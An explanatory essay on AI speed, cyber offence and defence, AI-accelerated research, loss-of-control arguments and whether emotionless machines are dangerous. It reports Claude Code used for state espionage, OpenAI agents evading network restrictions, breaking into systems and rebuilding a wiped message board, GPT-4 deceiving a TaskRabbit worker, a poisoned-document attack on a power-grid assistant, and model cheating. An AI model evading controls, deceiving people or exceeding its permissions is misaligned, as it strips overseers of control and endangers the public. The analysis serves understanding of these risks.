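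In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code to spy on about 30 organisations. The attackers got into a small number of them. By the company's estimate, AI did 80–90% of the work, often making several requests a second, and people stepped in at only four to six decision points in each campaign. Speed increased a familiar harm by letting a few people attempt more break-ins than they could have managed by hand. The attacks were still unreliable because Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found or invented passwords that didn't work, but these errors did little to hinder the attackers, who could try elsewhere.

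Defenders also have less time to install fixes. When a software maker announces a flaw, attackers try to exploit it before customers have updated their systems. The security firm Mandiant estimated that the average time between a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023. AI can't have caused most of that fall, because the models of 2023 were poor at hacking, but it may well have shortened the time since then.

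Suppose attackers need five days to prepare an attack after a software flaw is announced, and a company needs 30 days to install the fix. The company is exposed for 25 days. If AI makes both sides ten times faster, the exposure shrinks to two and a half days, but if only the attackers speed up, it grows to 29.5. Speeding up both sides equally therefore seems to favour defenders, unless attackers also hit ten times as many systems a day, in which case they hit as many in total as before. The outcome depends largely on whether defenders can use the speed available to them to install fixes sooner.

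The owners of power stations and water works often can't install fixes quickly. *SoK*, a review of AI and critical infrastructure by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), describes operators who run old equipment continuously and have few chances to test a change. Writing a fix faster does little for an operator who can't install it until the next planned shutdown. Thapa and colleagues want researchers to judge defences partly by the time from detecting a problem to containing it, which is close to *T* in the harm-rate model.

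Defenders can search their own software before attackers do, which gives them one advantage. In November 2024 Google reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most smartphones. SQLite's developers fixed it on the day Google told them, before the faulty code appeared in an official release, and Google said no users were affected.

Customers didn't need to install a fix in that case, so attackers couldn't take advantage of a delay in installing one. A slower search might have left the flaw in the next release for someone else to find. But one example can't show whether defenders or attackers usually find flaws first. SQLite's code is public, so attackers can search it with similar tools, and they need only one flaw that the defenders have missed.

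### What makes a fast machine safe

Fast machines do best at narrow tasks. The F-16's system only pulls the plane up, and the automated checker that caught far more dangerous commands than people did only has to allow or block an action. Waymo's task is much broader, and many of its remaining failures have little to do with reaction speed. Braking sooner won't help, for example, if a car doesn't recognise a flood. Smart Cities Dive mentions cars that drove into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses or got in the way of emergency vehicles.

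A fast machine also needs a reliable signal, because it may act before anyone can check the signal. Shaun Khalfan, PayPal's security chief, told the March conference that his company leaves people out of the decision only when it has "100% certainty" that a pattern is harmful. Few signals are that reliable. Suppose a company has a million log-ins a day, 100 of them by intruders, and a detector that judges 99.9% of log-ins correctly. The detector will catch nearly all the intruders but also lock out about 1,000 customers a day. The company should probably let it act at once if those customers can get back in by typing a code from their phones. But if they are doctors who need patients' records, the company needs a better signal or a gentler response.

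The harm a false alarm does depends on the machine's default, the action it takes when a situation is unclear or something has gone wrong. For a car in a city, stopping is usually safe, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a power company can't always isolate a suspicious controller without blacking out a town. Even a default that is usually safe can be wrong in a particular case. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, another robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but still hit her. Its software misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car followed its normal procedure and pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

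Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment" for AI in critical infrastructure. The system gets narrow permissions, works in isolation from other equipment, can reverse its changes, and needs a person's approval at set points. In one of their hypothetical cases, an attacker alters a document that a power company's AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a plausible but dangerous switching operation to a tired operator. Limiting what the assistant can reach and rehearsing a fallback would help even if nobody spotted the altered document.

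Limits also need testing, and retesting when they change. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, without fully reassessing what would happen if it activated by mistake. Security software can fail in a similar way. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers' computers a routine update to help them recognise new attacks, but the update was faulty. By the time the company withdrew it 78 minutes later, about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, disrupting airlines and hospitals around the world.

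If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those machines first and waited to see whether they kept running, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since promised to release such updates in stages. The last customers will then get their protection later, perhaps by an hour or a day, which may be too late for some of them if an attack is already spreading.

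## Could AI change the world faster than societies can respond?

CrowdStrike can send out an update in stages because it alone decides when each group of customers receives it. Nobody has such control over AI as a whole. Several companies and countries are building more capable systems, and each can slow only its own work. Some people therefore fear that AI will change the world faster than governments, courts and the public can react, even if every machine has an attentive operator.

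### The argument from loss of control

AI Impacts sets out the catastrophic version of this fear in four steps:

1. AI may cause very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
2. People have less control over faster changes, because they need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response.
3. Events could become so fast that people play almost no part in deciding them.
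4. If people stop taking part in choosing the future, it will probably be bad by human standards.

AI Impacts also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who worried in 2021 about "warning shots", early accidents that reveal a danger before it becomes overwhelming. If highly capable systems arrive soon after the first serious accident, researchers and governments will have little time to learn from it.

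It is hard to dispute that people have less control when they have less time to respond. The claim that they could end up with almost no influence on events is much stronger, because even a government that always reacts a year late changes what happens next.

The last step depends on the machines' goals rather than their speed. Machines with the right goals might run things well without us, so this step holds only if the goals are wrong or at least uncertain, as Wiener assumed in his warning. Weizenbaum's objection to handing over decisions doesn't depend on speed either, since people can hand them to slow machines.

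### Minds that run faster than ours

The best-known description of a fast mind is the "speed superintelligence" in philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. His simplest example is a detailed computer copy of a human brain. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of thinking in one working day. Such a mind needn't be cleverer than the person it was copied from. At 10,000 times human speed, it would experience a one-hour meeting with its supervisors as lasting more than a year.

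Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes something similar in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), but expects it much sooner, perhaps in 2027. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, who can take ten mental actions for every one of ours. He writes that powerful AI would absorb information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world and the software it uses might slow it down.

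A fast AI would still have to wait for a cell culture to grow or a telescope to collect light, so a thousand years' worth of thinking would produce less than a thousand years' worth of science.

### When does a response come too late?

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, trouble is possible when the usual interval between consequential changes to AI systems is shorter than the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. This condition holds, for example, if an important new ability arrives every three months and each one takes a year to deal with.

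Faster change does not necessarily leave society further and further behind. Existing safeguards may cover a change, as when a law against fraud applies to fraud committed with a new model. A developer can also delay a release until a response is ready, and some changes are too small to need one.

Societies can also respond to several changes at once. If four new AI abilities appear each year and four teams each spend a year dealing with one, the backlog stays at four. It grows only if changes arrive faster than people finish dealing with them, for example if the teams complete only three responses a year. Even a steady backlog can be dangerous if one of the unanswered changes allows irreversible harm.

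Sienicki and Sienicki describe the gap as the capabilities of AI minus society's capacity to control them, but concede that nobody has a common scale for measuring both. Rising capabilities alone therefore don't show that control is falling behind. Assessing AI capabilities may also be getting slower. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

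An incident at OpenAI shows on a small scale how AI can act faster than people respond. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents in the company's internal training and tests evaded network restrictions between May and July 2026. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. OpenAI then wiped a message board the agents had been using, but they built a new one within days of the tests restarting.

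Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. They see building systems faster than anyone can check them as a choice, not an unavoidable result of the limits of science. These figures would show whether the time for checking was shrinking, though not whether the checks were any good.

### How much can faster thinking speed things up?

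Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 80 spent thinking and 20 spent on other work, such as building equipment and waiting for results. An AI system that thinks 100 times as fast cuts the 80 weeks to 0.8, but the other 20 remain. The project now takes 20.8 weeks, which is about 4.8 times as fast.

If thinking takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

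| Share of work that is thinking (*p*) | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*). Bostrom's mind, running a million times as fast, would finish the 100-week project only slightly sooner than one running 100 times as fast. Halving the 20 weeks of other work would help far more, raising the speed-up for the slower mind from 4.8 to 9.3.

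Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's AI systems now write so much code that the people who review it have become a bottleneck. It also describes limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. For example, learning what a drug does over decades of use takes decades, and an election can't take place earlier than the constitution allows.

*p* is hard to know, and it can change. Better thinking may reduce the number of experiments a project needs, and a laboratory can run ten experiments at once. In his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicted that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up. If *s* is 100, that requires *p* to be about 91%. This looks high for a field in which drug trials take years, unless AI also greatly reduces the waiting. AI can also add slow work, such as checking its output.

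The same formula applies to society's response. Suppose a technology changes significantly every two years and a regulator takes two years to deal with each change, so it just keeps up. Thinking makes up 95% of the work of developing the technology but only half of the regulator's work, with the rest going to hearings, public consultation and votes. If both sides then get AI that thinks 100 times as fast, a new version appears about every six weeks, while the regulator still needs about a year for each one. The regulator works twice as fast as before, but about eight new versions appear in the time it takes to deal with one.

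### The case that institutions set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, getting people to use them, and reorganising work around them. The later steps depend on people, companies and laws, which change slowly even when research moves fast. Electricity is one of their examples. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines around electric motors.

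Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. The survey is now old, but it shows that many people can try a tool without relying on it much. In high-risk work such as medicine, safety rules and the harm errors can do slow adoption further. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, *p* is low for most of the economy, and society will have time to notice problems and adjust.

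One reply is that some workplaces have few of these brakes. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its own systems. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, it wrote more than 80%, a change that took about 15 months rather than 40 years. Software is probably the most favourable case for fast adoption, and a company that makes coding agents is unusually willing to use them. But people worried about a runaway process are most concerned with how fast AI companies move.

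Slow institutions don't always slow the harm from AI. In the first weeks of an Anthropic project, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, many more than people could quickly repair. The procedures that delay a hospital's adoption of AI may also delay its software repairs, giving attackers more time to exploit the flaws.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case is therefore strongest for changes that need millions of people to cooperate, like a new way of running schools. It is weaker for cyberattacks and for AI research, where a few hundred people with enough computers can do a lot.

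### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI research gets special attention because its advances could speed up further research. Suppose that each advance equal to a year of today's progress doubles the speed of research. The first takes a year, the next six months and the one after that three months, so an unlimited number of advances would fit into two years. Bottlenecks prevent this. If 5% of the original work can't go any faster, each advance must take at least about 18 days. That would still be far too fast for a legislature, so a bottleneck would give societies enough time to respond only if it were large.

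The most impressive figures measure activity. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median guess was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, and Anthropic thinks that is somewhat high too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's researchers used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such numbers because people still choose what to work on and computing power is limited.

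Agents look less capable when measured by the tasks they complete. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) estimates that in October agents working without help completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of the complex coding jobs for running models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

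*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with forecasts based on benchmarks. The comparison uses the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the same models, the benchmark estimate is 33 times the estimate from OpenAI's real work and 41 times the one from Google's. For the best models on 1 September, benchmarks suggested 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's data suggested about 12 minutes. Part of the difference may come from real tasks that nobody could have completed as stated, but a gap this wide is a good reason not to estimate research speed from benchmarks.

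AI models are also weak at choosing what to do next. Anthropic asked its models what they would have done at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the person's choice 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, chosen because the person had made a good decision, the models' suggestions beat the person's choice only about 20% of the time.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure progress itself. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast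 since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4 times. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

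Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that she thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", a doubling of the pace that is plausibly due to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

METR's central figures suggest a smaller effect from AI alone. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.6. If the staff produce four times as much, as they guess, the bottleneck formula gives a *p* of about a half, which means even infinitely fast staff would only double the pace. This estimate is very rough because it mixes a poll from March with data from later months, and *p* would be higher if the staff had exaggerated. It would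 also rise if AI took over more of the remaining work, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, suggests instead that Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning models later than OpenAI did. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced them, and Anthropic's scores made a similar jump in late 2025. The industry's best scores have therefore sped up only once, though they might have sped up again if coding agents had added a second push. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, also found acceleration in three of four measures of capability and linked it to reasoning models. METR agrees that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, so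 the dispute is mainly about what has driven progress since then.

OpenAI has also published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its training as an assistant begins. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra and Denain calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

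A sevenfold change in the slope doesn't mean that research is going seven times as fast. The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and got the gains from two years of ordinary human research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Later stages of training brought large gains in those years, but this measure misses them. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two general indexes of capability show no break like the one in the loss.

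AI is very probably speeding up AI research, but most estimates of its effect on progress are well below the figures for code or agent hours. The evidence best fits a speedup factor between one and two. That is enough to give societies less time to respond, but it doesn't yet show that progress will keep accelerating on its own.

### Does AI speed up the response as well?

AI Impacts lists several counterarguments to its own four steps, and the most important is that AI also helps people detect and deal with dangers. Automated checkers and fast software repairs already do this. AI can speed up safety research too. In April 2026, Anthropic gave AI agents the open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers working for about a week had closed 23% of the gap between poor supervision and training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours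 of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Results like this help most when the people who get them can act on them. An AI company could use a better method of supervision in its next model, but a parliament that got a perfect draft law overnight would still have to debate it. It should, because the delay gives people who would suffer from a bad law a chance to object. So AI will probably speed up technical responses much more than political ones.

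AI Impacts also argues that the same reasoning would count against many other technologies. Railways, the telegraph and the internet all made events move faster, and people could have warned each time that society would lose control. Most of those warnings would have been wrong, so such a warning about AI is weak evidence unless AI differs in some relevant way. The best candidate for such a difference is that AI can make decisions itself. A telegram reached a minister in minutes, but the minister still chose the reply. This difference supports concern about handing decisions to AI, but gives much less reason to worry about using AI to develop new medicines or materials, which people can test and regulate as they do others.

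It is also unclear whether AI will speed up progress more than other important technologies have, or how much deliberate steering has contributed to humanity's survival so far. Markets, habits and luck have also helped. This should lower confidence in the last of the four steps, but it is a poor reason to give up steering, because nobody knows how much of our luck depended on having time to correct mistakes. Finally, AI Impacts seems right that a claim about human extinction needs much stronger evidence than one about a smaller disaster. Late laws, successful computer attacks and a few badly supervised AI systems would do serious harm, but people could still recover.

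People can also slow the changes rather than speed up the response. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the break-ins. On 7 August it restricted work on its new Astra model, whose share of the computers used for that kind of training fell by 59% within a week. Researchers then used the spare computers for other models, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. A single company can respond within weeks, but restricting one model may barely slow its research overall.

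Slowing several companies is harder. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed, but each company could still fall behind if it slowed alone. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants mandatory safety rules as well as voluntary restraint.

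In November Pachocki made a more specific proposal, which Kaplan (2026) discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Companies would agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This addresses the timing condition, because the next change would have to wait for the response. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports shared measures but warns that pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn much of their skill at coding and science. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its models considerably more capable.

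Any agreement would also need a way to catch cheating. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, but notes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo. The inspections and trust behind past arms-control agreements took decades to build.

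## Is a mind without emotion dangerous?

Slowing AI down would give people more time to respond, but it would do little about the other worry, that machines lack the feelings that stop most people from hurting each other. Writers draw opposite conclusions from this lack. According to the *psychopath argument*, an unfeeling machine can know every rule and still do terrible things, because no feeling restrains it. According to the *no-motive argument*, such a machine has no reason to do them, because it has no greed, lust for power or desire for revenge.

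The two arguments concern different effects of emotion. Pity and guilt often restrain people, while anger and ambition often drive them to act. A mind without emotion would lack both influences, and whether that makes it safer depends partly on what else motivates it.

### The perfect psychopath

The comparison with psychopaths predates ChatGPT. A philosophical argument from 2010 rests on the view that morality depends on emotion. On this view, if robots have no feelings, programmers can at most give them rules to follow, and such "psychopathic" robots would be dangerous. But people can't look inside one another either, so they judge each other's feelings and morals by appearances. According to the same argument, robots that learned to appear emotional and moral might fit into society in much the same way.

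The Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano attributes the danger to a lack of consciousness. In a 2023 essay, summarised by Futurism, he wrote that evolution gave people consciousness as part of a "tool kit" for empathy and cooperation, and that without it we would all be sociopaths. He wants engineers to build machines that understand that other minds exist. He still believes that we are building sociopathic machines and that conscious AI would be safer, according to PRISM's podcast page *Michael Graziano*. But human psychopaths are conscious, so they must lack something else. In *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, VanRullen (2025) more cautiously writes that consciousness seems necessary for empathy but is not enough for it.

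Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, make a narrower argument about patient care. It depends on the difference between *cognitive empathy*, knowing what another person feels, and *affective empathy*, being moved by it. Fabes, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship*, note that the two usually occur together in people. Psychopathic patients, however, can be very good at cognitive empathy while having none of the remorse that goes with affective empathy. Montemayor and colleagues fear that AI will have the same combination and will manipulate vulnerable patients by imitating care.

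Montemayor and colleagues cite studies in which patients told their doctors more, trusted them more and coped better with a cancer diagnosis if they felt that the doctor was emotionally in tune with them. These studies measured what patients perceived, so a convincing imitation might bring some of the same benefits. Montemayor and colleagues would still object, because they consider the imitation misleading. That is a serious objection, but the harm is far from the violence that the word "psychopath" suggests.

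The 2023 Route Fifty essay *Giving AI direct control over anything is a bad idea* describes a highly intelligent system without emotion, empathy or a moral compass as "the perfect psychopath". In its main example, an AI given the power to solve the climate crisis decides to get rid of most people because they cause the pollution. Pity would probably stop a human official from doing this. But the AI would also be harmless if its goal included keeping people alive or if, as the essay recommends, it could only give advice.

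In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) argues that no such safeguard is reliable for long. In his view, fully understanding why hurting others is wrong requires having felt pain, which requires a central nervous system. He thinks a machine's ethics would rest on calculation alone, so it could drop them whenever the calculation changed and would always be "one processing cycle away from potentially becoming psychopathic".

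One of Stewart's examples is GPT-4, which told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment and needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. Stewart writes that it lied without embarrassment or regret. But Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports from the transcripts that researchers had told the model to hire a person and given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the false name Mary Brown. GPT-4 made up the impairment, but people had already planned the deception.

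### Losing emotion after brain damage

The best-known patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio became a danger mainly to himself after brain damage dulled his emotions, which suggests that emotion is not the main thing that holds people back from harming others. The patient, whom Damasio called Elliot, was a successful businessman until a tumour damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps connect decisions with emotions. He still did well on tests of intelligence and moral reasoning, but disturbing pictures no longer moved him. He lost his job, put his savings into a bad venture and divorced twice. When a tester asked how he would handle awkward social situations, he listed plenty of sensible options, then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

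In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues gave a card game to six patients with this kind of damage and 44 healthy people. Every ten cards from either of two risky decks won $1,000 but lost $1,250, while every ten from either of two safer decks won $500 and lost $250. Over 100 cards, healthy people learned to prefer the safer decks, but the patients kept going back to the risky ones. In later experiments, healthy people began to sweat slightly before they reached for a risky card, but the patients did not. Damasio concluded that bodily feelings warn people away from bad choices.

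The patients may simply have had trouble unlearning an early preference for the risky decks, which pay well at first. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the penalties came early, similar patients did as well as healthy people.

The case of a woman known as S.M. comes closer to showing what happens when a person loses a single emotion. A rare disease destroyed both of her amygdalae, small structures deep in the brain, and she feels almost no fear of outside threats. Researchers who have studied her for decades report that she keeps walking into danger and that attackers have threatened her with a knife and a gun, but not that she endangers others.

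Other studies do link brain damage of Elliot's kind to aggression. In 1996 Jordan Grafman and colleagues compared 279 American veterans with head injuries from Vietnam with 57 uninjured men. Those with ventromedial damage scored higher for aggression, though this was mostly verbal confrontation. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had grown up to lie, steal and attack people without apparent remorse, and unlike Elliot they also reasoned poorly about moral questions. Emotion may therefore matter more for learning to behave well than for continuing to do so. Two cases can't establish this, though, and such damage also weakens self-control.

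In 2007 Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues tested moral judgement by giving 50 written scenarios to six patients with ventromedial damage, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. In the hardest scenarios, the only way to save several people was to hurt one of them directly, for example by smothering a crying baby so that soldiers wouldn't find a group in hiding. The patients were more willing than either comparison group to accept the harm. Their answers were normal when the harm was less direct or served only a selfish purpose.

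This is probably the best human evidence for the coldness in the climate example. The patients, whose emotional response was weaker, more often accepted a terrible act that led to a better overall outcome, but they did not become indifferent to harm in general. In 2010 Young and colleagues found that nine such patients also judged failed attempts to harm someone, such as an unsuccessful poisoning, more leniently than other people did, as if the outcome mattered more to them than the intention.

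However, people don't always do what they say they would do in an imaginary dilemma, and philosophers disagree about whether the patients' answers were worse. The patients also weren't emotionless. They tend to feel less compassion and guilt, but many get angry or frustrated easily. Their anger can still drive them to act, with less compassion and guilt to restrain them, whereas the machine in the no-motive argument has no emotions to drive or restrain it.

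### Is it the coldness that makes psychopaths dangerous?

Studies disagree on whether psychopaths know moral rules but don't care about them, or don't fully understand them. In 1995 James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in British secure hospitals. The psychopaths made little distinction between moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class, which suggested that they didn't fully understand the rules. But they treated both as serious, possibly to impress the researchers. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave a similar test to 109 prisoners, but made it harder to condemn everything by telling them how many of the acts were moral wrongs. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

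A 2018 meta-analysis of studies covering 4,376 people found only weak correlations, of 0.10 to 0.16, between psychopathy and unusual moral judgements. The popular description of psychopathy therefore seems roughly right.

Psychopathic offenders commit more violence than other offenders, but coldness may not be the reason. Psychologists usually measure psychopathy with a 20-item checklist. Some items concern coldness and manipulation, such as a lack of remorse, while others concern impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour, such as poor control of temper. In 2010 Min Yang, Stephen Wong and Jeremy Coid combined studies of how well such measures predict violence. The impulsive and antisocial items predicted it moderately well, but among men the cold items did no better than chance. Most people in these studies were already offenders or psychiatric patients, so coldness might still help explain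 how they got there.

Among adults more generally, low empathy also predicts aggression only weakly. In 2014 David Vachon, Donald Lynam and Jarrod Johnson combined 106 results from studies of students, prisoners and the general public, and found a correlation of −0.11 between empathy and aggression. The correlation was −0.20 for verbal aggression, −0.12 for physical aggression and −0.09 for sexual aggression. If both traits follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.11 means that 53 or 54 of every 100 people with below-average empathy are more aggressive than average, compared with 46 or 47 of every 100 with above-average empathy.

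The true link between low empathy and aggression could be stronger than the studies found, because most of them relied on a few questionnaires in which people rated their own empathy. Vachon and Lynam later developed a questionnaire that also asked about contrary feelings, such as enjoying other people's pain. Those feelings had a much stronger link to aggression. If this is right, cruel feelings are more dangerous than a lack of empathy, and a machine with no emotions would lack cruel feelings as well as empathy.

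Coldness in psychopaths may also be less fixed than it looks. Stewart cites brain scans as evidence that their empathy is fake. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched videos of hands caressing, hitting or rejecting each other. The offenders' brains responded less, but the difference shrank considerably when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the videos felt. Some psychopaths may therefore be able to empathise but usually fail to. Giving a machine the capacity for pity wouldn't be enough if nothing ensured that the machine used it at the right moment.

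### When empathy does harm

In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that feeling what others feel is a poor guide to helping them. He compares empathy to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. Empathy favours people who are nearby, attractive or similar to us, and the suffering of a thousand strangers doesn't feel a thousand times as bad as the suffering of one.

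One of his examples is a 1995 experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues. Participants heard about Sheri, a seriously ill ten-year-old on a charity's waiting list, and could move her ahead of children who were needier or had waited longer. About three quarters of those who had tried to imagine her feelings moved her up, compared with about a third of those who had tried to stay objective. Empathy for Sheri led more participants to harm children they hadn't heard about.

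Empathy can also make people aggressive. In a 2014 experiment by Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin, people who felt for a student short of money gave her rival in a contest more of a painfully hot sauce, even though the rival had done nothing wrong. Politicians can use the same reaction by describing an enemy's victims in detail before calling for a war. Soldiers sometimes take revenge out of love for dead comrades. VanRullen points out that humans created nuclear weapons and global warming despite having empathy.

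Bloom also co-wrote *In praise of empathic AI* with Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues. The paper argues that AI can express empathy without the biases that affect people. That could be an advantage when a machine allocates something scarce. For example, a program that ranked the children on Sheri's waiting list by need would not move her up because of her story, though it could have other biases learned from its data.

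Bloom wants people to rely on reason and on compassion, by which he means caring about others' welfare without sharing their pain. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* makes a similar distinction, treating concern for others and readiness to help as a third kind of empathy. So people can sometimes do without the feeling that the psychopath argument treats as essential, as long as they still care what happens to others. But human compassion is itself a feeling, so Bloom's argument doesn't show that an unfeeling machine could have a reliable substitute for it.

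### What a psychopath has that a machine may lack

A psychopath who cheats a pensioner usually wants something, such as money, status or excitement. Evolution and experience gave him those desires, and a lack of pity lets him act on them. A machine with no pity might have no such desires. Suppose a person has 100 opportunities a year to gain by hurting someone, and pity or guilt stops him 98 times, so he does two harmful things. A machine that feels neither temptation nor pity does none. But if harming someone would help with its assigned task five times a year, and nothing else stops it, the machine does five harmful things without having any cruel desires.

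A psychopath may flatter a victim to exploit her, but a machine's charm can have a different cause. Fabes and colleagues trace the warmth and agreeableness of AI companions to training, in which human raters often preferred convincing answers that confirmed their beliefs over accurate ones. They also argue that the model has no interest in the relationship when no conversation is under way. If it sends a "good morning" the user didn't ask for, a scheduling program has prompted it to write one. The flattery can still mislead a lonely user, and the company may profit from it, but the selfish motive is then the company's.

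A machine can also be built so that it can't break certain rules, whereas a psychopath can choose to ignore a law he knows. A payment program, for example, can't spend $20,000 from an account that holds $10,000. This advantage is smaller in language models because developers train many of their rules into them as tendencies, and Gray Swan's tests found that models differ nearly 80-fold in how often they cheat. For the most dangerous actions, a limit outside the model is therefore better than one that depends on the model's good behaviour.

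The comparison with psychopaths may understate the danger in one way. Roughly one adult in a hundred meets the strict criteria for psychopathy, so most people around a psychopath have normal restraints and may notice the problem or refuse to go along. If a million offices use the same model, its weaknesses appear in all of them. An office that replaces ten clerks with ten copies of one agent loses the chance that one clerk will feel uneasy and object.

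### No feelings, no motive

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with ambition. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and points out that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. Tyrants and psychopathic killers, he says, got their desires from natural selection, which shaped the human brain. In his view, people who expect a clever machine to overthrow its makers are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto it.

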